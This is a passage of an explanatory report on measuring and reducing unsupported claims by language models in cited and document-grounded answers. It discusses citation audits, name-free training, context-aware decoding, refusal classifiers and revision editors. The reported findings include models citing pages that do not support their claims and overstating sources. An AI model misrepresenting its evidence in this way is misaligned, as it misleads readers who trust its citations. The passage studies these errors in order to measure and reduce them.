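The 15.9% rate depends on the judge. The rate was 10.6% with a second judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, and people without medical training who checked a sample also flagged fewer citations than the main judge did. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, but a small sample checked against full texts gave a similar rate of 16.1%. Another 46.7% of citations supported only part of the claim, and 37.4% fully supported it. The audit covered only GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, and most of the citations came from DeepSeek-V4.

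On the open web, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a much larger gap between working links and supported claims. They had 14 models research questions and write reports with citations. For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page may well assume that it supports the claim.

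Onweller and colleagues then changed the maximum number of times an agent could use its search tools. This is the share of claims that the cited page supported:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, many of the unsupported claims come from pages the agent did read, but it mixed up which page contained what.

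The scoring may also have contributed. When several sentences in a row had no citation, the software linked them all to the next one. This matches how many people write, but it also means that an uncited claim can count as a false citation. If deeper research led to longer passages between citations, measured support would fall even if each citation was right for the sentence directly before it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it does show that letting an agent search more doesn't guarantee better-supported claims. With GPT-5.4, support was far worse when the agent searched more.

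### Missing citations and evidence the model has read

A claim without a citation is the hardest to interpret because the reader has nothing to check. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models relevant sections of four medical guidelines and 222 questions based on the guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every medical claim. Because every model received the same fixed sections, the researchers could locate some of the missing support by comparing each claim with its quotation and then with everything the model had been able to read.

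Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. A reader who saw only the answer and the quotation might conclude that the model had added the week from memory.

The researchers then had a judge model search the supplied sections for the missing details. With the evidence it found, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%:

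| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotations | Supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

GPT-5.4 looks twice as reliable as Claude Opus 5 when the two are judged only by their quotations, but the difference shrinks to less than eight points after the search. Most of the original gap therefore came from how much each model quoted. Opus 5 wrote longer sentences with more details to support, which explains part of the difference, but GPT-5.4 also did better on sentences of similar length.

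Of Opus 5's 658 claims, 98 still lacked full support after the search. In 54 of these, it overstated the source by making a recommendation firmer, applying it to more people or turning an association into a cause. Another 13 never had a valid quotation. The remaining 31 or so, 5% of all claims, added a detail that the judge could not find in the sections. These are the most likely cases of gap-filling, and they are far fewer than the 63% of claims that had at first seemed to lack full support.

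Claude Haiku 4.5's 38.6% is probably too low, because the search for evidence covered only claims whose quotations gave partial support and left out the many claims that had no valid quotation.

Even the number of claims with no citation depends on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues linked each citation only to the nearest claim before it, a much stricter rule than Onweller and colleagues used. By this measure, GPT-4.1 mini left 50.4% of its claims uncited, partly because it tended to put its citations at the end of the answer. Under the looser rule, many of those claims would have had a citation, though perhaps one that didn't support them.

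This was a favourable test because every question had an answer in the guidelines, and the models did not have to search or write a long report. A research agent that can't access a database has no such evidence to recover. The recovery also depends on one judge model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash. It agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 verdicts about quotations, but searching a long text for support is a different task. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are newer than the models in the web tests, so the results don't show how they would behave as research agents.

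A statement with a missing or incomplete citation may still come from something the agent read, so proving gap-filling requires a record of everything it read. *DeepTRACE* compares statements with all the sources a report lists, which is better than checking only the cited one, but an agent may have read other pages that it never listed.

A system can also record the evidence for each claim as it writes. In *ScientistOne* (2026), a system for automated research, the writing model tags each claim with its evidence, such as a citation or a line in an experiment log, or marks it "unsourced". Software compares numbers with the log, and a judge model checks whether the abstract of a cited paper supports the claim. The system then deletes claims that are marked "unsourced" or have faulty tags. This should remove gap-filling that the model marks, but it could also delete a well-supported claim with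 a badly written tag. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the system should search what the model has already read before deleting anything.

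## Models trained without names, and other ways to weaken recall

The remedies described so far leave a model's memory in place and try to control when the model uses it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to keep most facts out of the memory. They trained models from scratch on text in which software had replaced the names of people, companies and places. A model that has never seen "Siemens" next to 1847 can't fill a gap by recalling that the company was founded that year. Other methods leave the training unchanged and intervene just before, during or just after the model's answer.

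### One sentence without its names

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Harlow Instruments moved from Leeds to York in 2003". A program finds each name, identifies its type and replaces it with a numbered placeholder, giving "ORGANIZATION12 moved from GPE7 to GPE31 in 2003". (GPE is a standard label for countries, cities and states.) A repeated name gets the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model can still follow who did what. In another document Harlow may be ORGANIZATION45, so the model can't link facts about the firm across documents.

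When someone uses the model, the software makes the same replacements in the question and the documents. If the question is where ORGANIZATION12 is based, the model outputs "GPE31", and the software turns this back into "York". A name that appears in neither the question nor the documents has no placeholder, so the model can't easily supply it from memory.

Cohen and colleagues kept dates and numbers in the training text because they thought it would make too little sense without them. A model can therefore still learn typical founding years from the many sentences like "ORGANIZATION45 was founded in 1962". The method should prevent the model from recalling a year for Harlow, but it probably won't stop the model from guessing one.

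The researchers checked 50 documents and estimate that the program also left 10–13% of names in place. They expect these to be mostly rare names, but the film title "Titanic" remains in one of their own examples.

### The matched comparison

For each nameless model, the researchers trained an ordinary one with the same design, amount of text and training settings. The main retrieval test used models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. A keyword search fetched five Wikipedia passages for each question. In FEVER, the third set in this table, a model must label claims as true, false or lacking enough information.

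| Questions | Score, ordinary → nameless | Abstained, ordinary → nameless |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 → 44.9 | 11% → 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 → 63.4 | 10% → 17% |
| FEVER | 79.6 → 84.2 | 13% → 20% |

The model trained without names scored higher and declined to answer more often. The scores seem to be F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so a score of 44.9 doesn't mean 44.9% of the answers were right.

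The scores in the table may also leave out the questions a model declined. In a related test where the models could choose whether to search, the nameless model searched for only 49% of the TriviaQA questions but scored 61.7. That is hard to explain if the score covers all the questions and the model can recall almost nothing. If the table's scores cover only attempted questions, multiplying them by the share attempted gives about 32 and 36 for Natural Questions, which would halve the improvement.

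These models are tiny by current standards. Even the longest training run used only 20 billion tokens, and Cohen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect would last with trillions. They also fine-tuned each model separately on training questions for each test, so none of the models was a general assistant.

Fine-tuning of this kind can teach a model which answers tend to be correct on a test. In one published example, the question was whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, but the software had replaced "microwave" with "PRODUCT195". The model trained without names correctly answered "No". Unless its context described the device, the model can't have worked this out from how microwaves heat things.

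### A score of 62.7 without the needed passage

Cohen and colleagues also split results by whether the search had found the passage with the answer. When it had, the ordinary model scored 86.1 and the model trained without names scored 89.4. When it hadn't, they scored 54.3 and 62.7 respectively. The 62.7 is surprisingly high for a model that has almost no recall and wasn't given the passage with the answer.

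These figures most likely come from FEVER, although the comparison doesn't name its data. A model's overall score should lie between its scores with and without the passage. The ordinary model's overall scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are both below 54.3, so neither dataset fits. Its overall score on FEVER, 79.6, does fit. If the figures are from FEVER, both models' scores imply that the search found the passage for about 80% of the claims.

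On FEVER, a model can be right without any evidence. No Wikipedia sentence settled the claim that Taylor Swift had written a song about artificial intelligence. The ordinary model answered "False", while the model trained without names answered "Not Enough Information", as a document assistant should. But FEVER also includes true and false claims whose evidence exists, and the search will have missed some of it. When the evidence is missed, admitting the gap counts as an error and a lucky guess counts as correct. The score combines both kinds of claim, so it can't show how often a model filled gaps.

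The test in which models chose whether to search is more useful because it also measured the rate of unsupported answers. With the model trained without names, that rate fell from 21.5% to 13.2% on Natural Questions and from 18.7% to 11.4% on TriviaQA. This model searched more often, so some of the drop may come from having more evidence.

### Did forgetting cause the improvement?

Cohen and colleagues attribute the better results to weaker recall, but their own variations make me-too explanations hard to exclude.

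 The placeholders could have helped in some other way, with the loss of recall as a side effect. This table shows average scores for 1.7-billion-parameter models when the context supplied the facts, and their recall without any context:

| Training | Score with the facts supplied | Recall without context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.1 | 34.1 |
| Half of the recognised names replaced | 44.5 | 20.9 |
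| Three quarters replaced | 47.3 | 9.0 |
| All replaced | 48.1 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary first, then further training with all replaced | 46.8 | 28.5 |

The model in the last row kept most of its recall and still achieved 3.7 of the 5 points of improvement. Replacing half of the names from the start reduced recall by more than twice as much and gained only 1.4 points. The extra training may account for some of the last row's gain, but a larger loss of recall clearly doesn't always bring a larger improvement.

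A second control supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a model on text in which they had replaced the real names with random names of the same type. This should also remove most facts about particular people and places, yet the score on Natural Questions rose only from 35.7 to 38.1.

Placeholders might help because they make reading easier. If the question and a passage both contain ORGANIZATION12, the model only has to match the label. When the researchers left real names in the FEVER test, the score of the model trained without names fell from 93.8 to 89.6, a drop of about half its usual lead over ordinary models. Matching labels therefore seems to explain only part of the benefit.

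### What a model loses with its recall

Without context, the 10-billion-token model's accuracy fell from 27.3% to 2.1% on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and from 24.7% to 1.1% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. This doesn't matter for an assistant that answers only from documents, but it makes the model unsuitable for general questions. Cohen and colleagues also expect the model to do worse than an ordinary one when a search fails.

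Reading also depends on background knowledge. In the earlier example, a train from Paris to Marseille shows that Ali's Paris is the one in France. A model trained without names is given only a train from GPE3 to GPE9 and can't draw that conclusion, so a context that is enough for an ordinary model may not be enough for this one.

A model can also use its memory to detect a false document, although ordinary models often fail to do so. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that a model answered 92.8% of one set of questions correctly from memory but only 36.0% when given misleading context. A method that compares the model's memory with the document can recover some of those answers, but a model trained without names has no such memory to compare.

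Training a model from scratch is an expensive way to get these results, especially since adding one instruction almost entirely stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from filling gaps in Mohammadi's test. Training without names would be easier to justify for a model that keeps guessing despite instructions, but nobody has yet tried it on a model large enough to settle whether it is justified there.

### Context-aware decoding

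Context-aware decoding weakens recall only while the model is writing. At each step, the model predicts the next word twice, once with the document and once without it. The software then favours words that the document has made more likely:

score = (1 + γ) × log(probability with the document) − γ × log(probability without it)

γ sets the strength of the adjustment, and γ = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose that, after "moved to York in", the model gives "2003" a probability of 60% with the document and 10% without it, and gives "2001" 30% with the document and 50% without it. With ordinary decoding, "2003" is twice as likely as "2001". With γ = 1, "2003" scores 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 and "2001" scores 0.3²/0.5 = 0.18, so "2003" becomes 20 times as likely as "2001".

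Context-aware decoding works well when the document contains the answer and memory contradicts it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, tested it on six open models. On passages that supported a false or altered answer, where following the passage counted as correct, it raised the average score by 7.8 points. On ordinary passages, it lowered the score by 2.1 points and turned 12.2% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Drawing a second answer at random turned only 2.7% wrong. One passage described a basketball team's two longest winning streaks, including one of 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, the model answered "111" with ordinary decoding and "two" with context-aware decoding.

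The formula can make matters worse when the document is thin. The Harlow document gives no founding year, but it does mention 2003, the year of the move. In the earlier table, "1987" had a probability of 9% after "founded in" and "2003" had 7%. If the probabilities without the document were 9% and 2%, γ = 1 would make "2003" almost three times as likely as "1987", and the software would replace a guess from memory with the year of the move.

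Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found this pattern with passages that were on topic but contained a plausible wrong detail instead of the answer. One question asked when the United States normalised relations with China. Without context, the model correctly answered 1 January 1979. The passage mentioned a major announcement in 1978, and the model then answered "1978", with or without context-aware decoding. These are the shares of exactly matching answers on the full set of such questions:

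| Model | No passage | Passage, ordinary decoding | Passage, context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.4% | 36.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.0% | 36.4% | 26.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 36.2% | 34.2% | 19.8% |

A more lenient judge model rated two of the three models higher with the passage than without it, so the passages themselves may do less harm than the table suggests. But it still rated context-aware decoding well below ordinary decoding for all three. *Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (2026) also reports that a similar method for questions about images got significantly worse as retrieval quality fell.

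Both teams propose fixes. Tao and Agrawal's fix returns to the prediction made without the document when the document changes that prediction little and the model is confident. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's result on the misleading passages from 11.4% to 66.0%, largely by restoring answers from memory, which breaks a documents-only rule.

Lee and colleagues keep a model's ordinary answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, they try up to two replacements that rely more heavily on the passage. This raised the score by 12.5 points on the altered passages and 2.3 on the ordinary ones, using 1.71 times as many tokens. On ordinary passages, it replaced only 4 of 24,639 correct answers with wrong ones.

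However, every passage in that test supported some answer. Even if no replacement passes the check, the procedure returns an answer instead of declining to answer. The check would also accept "2003" as Harlow's founding year, because "2003" appears in the document.

### Reading the internal state before the answer

In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) try to detect thin evidence before the model writes anything, without weakening its recall. Earlier studies had found that models often register missing information internally and answer anyway. Like selective answering, this method takes the decision whether to answer away from the model, but it uses the model's internal state instead of a separate rater.

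The researchers took 2,391 questions and replaced the names in their documents with invented ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then made three sets of five documents for each question. One set contained the answer, one lacked it, and one contained two conflicting answers.

As the model reads the question and documents, software records each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression to classify these activations as "answer", "refuse" or "conflict", and they kept the layer whose classifier did best on separate questions. In use, the system lets the model answer only if the classifier outputs "answer".

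Across 16 models, the classifier was right 69% to 91% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. This table compares it with the average of four prompts that told the model when to decline:

| Model | Answerable questions recognised, prompts → classifier | Other questions wrongly passed as answerable, prompts → classifier |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% → 69% | 19% → 7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73% → 85% | 28% → 8% |
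| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 41% → 86% | 19% → 6% |

The classifier passed far fewer questions that couldn't be answered from the documents, and it recognised more of the answerable ones. It still held back 14% to 31% of the answerable questions, though the model might have got some of those wrong anyway.

Prompting can work better than the averages suggest. For gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the test, the best single prompt was right 82% of the time, the same as the classifier. Many of the other models were base models or very small ones that ignored the instruction to decline.

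The trade-off changes if most questions are answerable, as they may be in a real product. If the documents covered 90 questions out of 100, the OLMo classifier would wrongly hold back answers to about 13 of those 90 while stopping about nine of the other ten. An operator could require more certainty before the system declines, but more unsupported answers would then get through.

The test is also easier than many of the cases of thin evidence described earlier, because its insufficient sets are less likely to contain near misses. The researchers made those sets by searching documents that mostly belonged to other questions. A classifier might do well partly by detecting that no document closely matches the question.

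Results on more natural material were mixed. On RAGTruth, the collection of answers checked against sources, the classifiers had 84–92% accuracy without further training, but their macro-F1, which averages performance on the two classes regardless of their size, was only 0.63–0.65. The high accuracy mostly reflects the common class, since a classifier with 92% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.65 would have an F1 of about 0.95 on that class and only about 0.35 on the rare one.

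Accuracy also depends on context length. When the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B's classifier on five documents and tested it on 20, accuracy fell from 84% to 68%. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

### Choosing the passages first, or revising afterwards

A classifier that stops a whole answer would block the entire Harlow profile, even though only one detail is missing. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews methods that work on single claims or sentences.

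In one of them, from Slobodkin and others (2024), the model chooses its evidence before it writes. It selects short spans from the documents, groups spans that can jointly support a sentence, and writes each sentence from its group. In the Harlow profile, one group could contain the move to York and another the number of staff. No span gives a founding year, so no group should lead to a sentence that requires one.

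Huang gives no figure for how much this reduces unsupported claims. A fact is lost if the model fails to select its span, and a sentence can become too strong if the span leaves out a qualifier. The model can also still add a detail while it writes, though a short span should make the addition easier to spot.

Revision works in the other order. RARR, a method from 2023, takes a finished draft, searches for evidence about its claims, checks whether they agree with the evidence, and edits those that don't. Huang compares it with EFEC, an editor trained for the task, on drafts answering Natural Questions. Both editors received the same evidence:

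| Editor | Gain in support, as judged by people | Drafts that kept their full original intent |
|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 12.9 points | 16.0% |
| RARR | 8.0 points | 90.0% |

EFEC scores better on support alone, but it changed the intended meaning of most drafts. An editor can always raise the supported share by deleting claims that are hard to support. These figures don't include correct answers that were withheld, so they can't be compared directly with the classifier's 14% to 31%.

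Huang separates the quantities that such a comparison would need:

errors among all questions = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers

A system that answers 40 out of 100 questions and gets six wrong makes fewer errors than one that answers 90 and gets nine wrong, but its error rate among the questions it answers is higher, at 15% compared with 10%. Similarly, a system trained with the three-valued reward may make fewer errors in total without having a lower error rate among its answers.

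Like Mohammadi, Huang recommends scoring the parts of an answer separately. A revision step that checks an answer only against the supplied documents can remove an unsupported date and keep a supported location. If the step searches the web, as RARR can, it might find a page that confirms Harlow's founding year and keep the claim, even though the user didn't supply that page.
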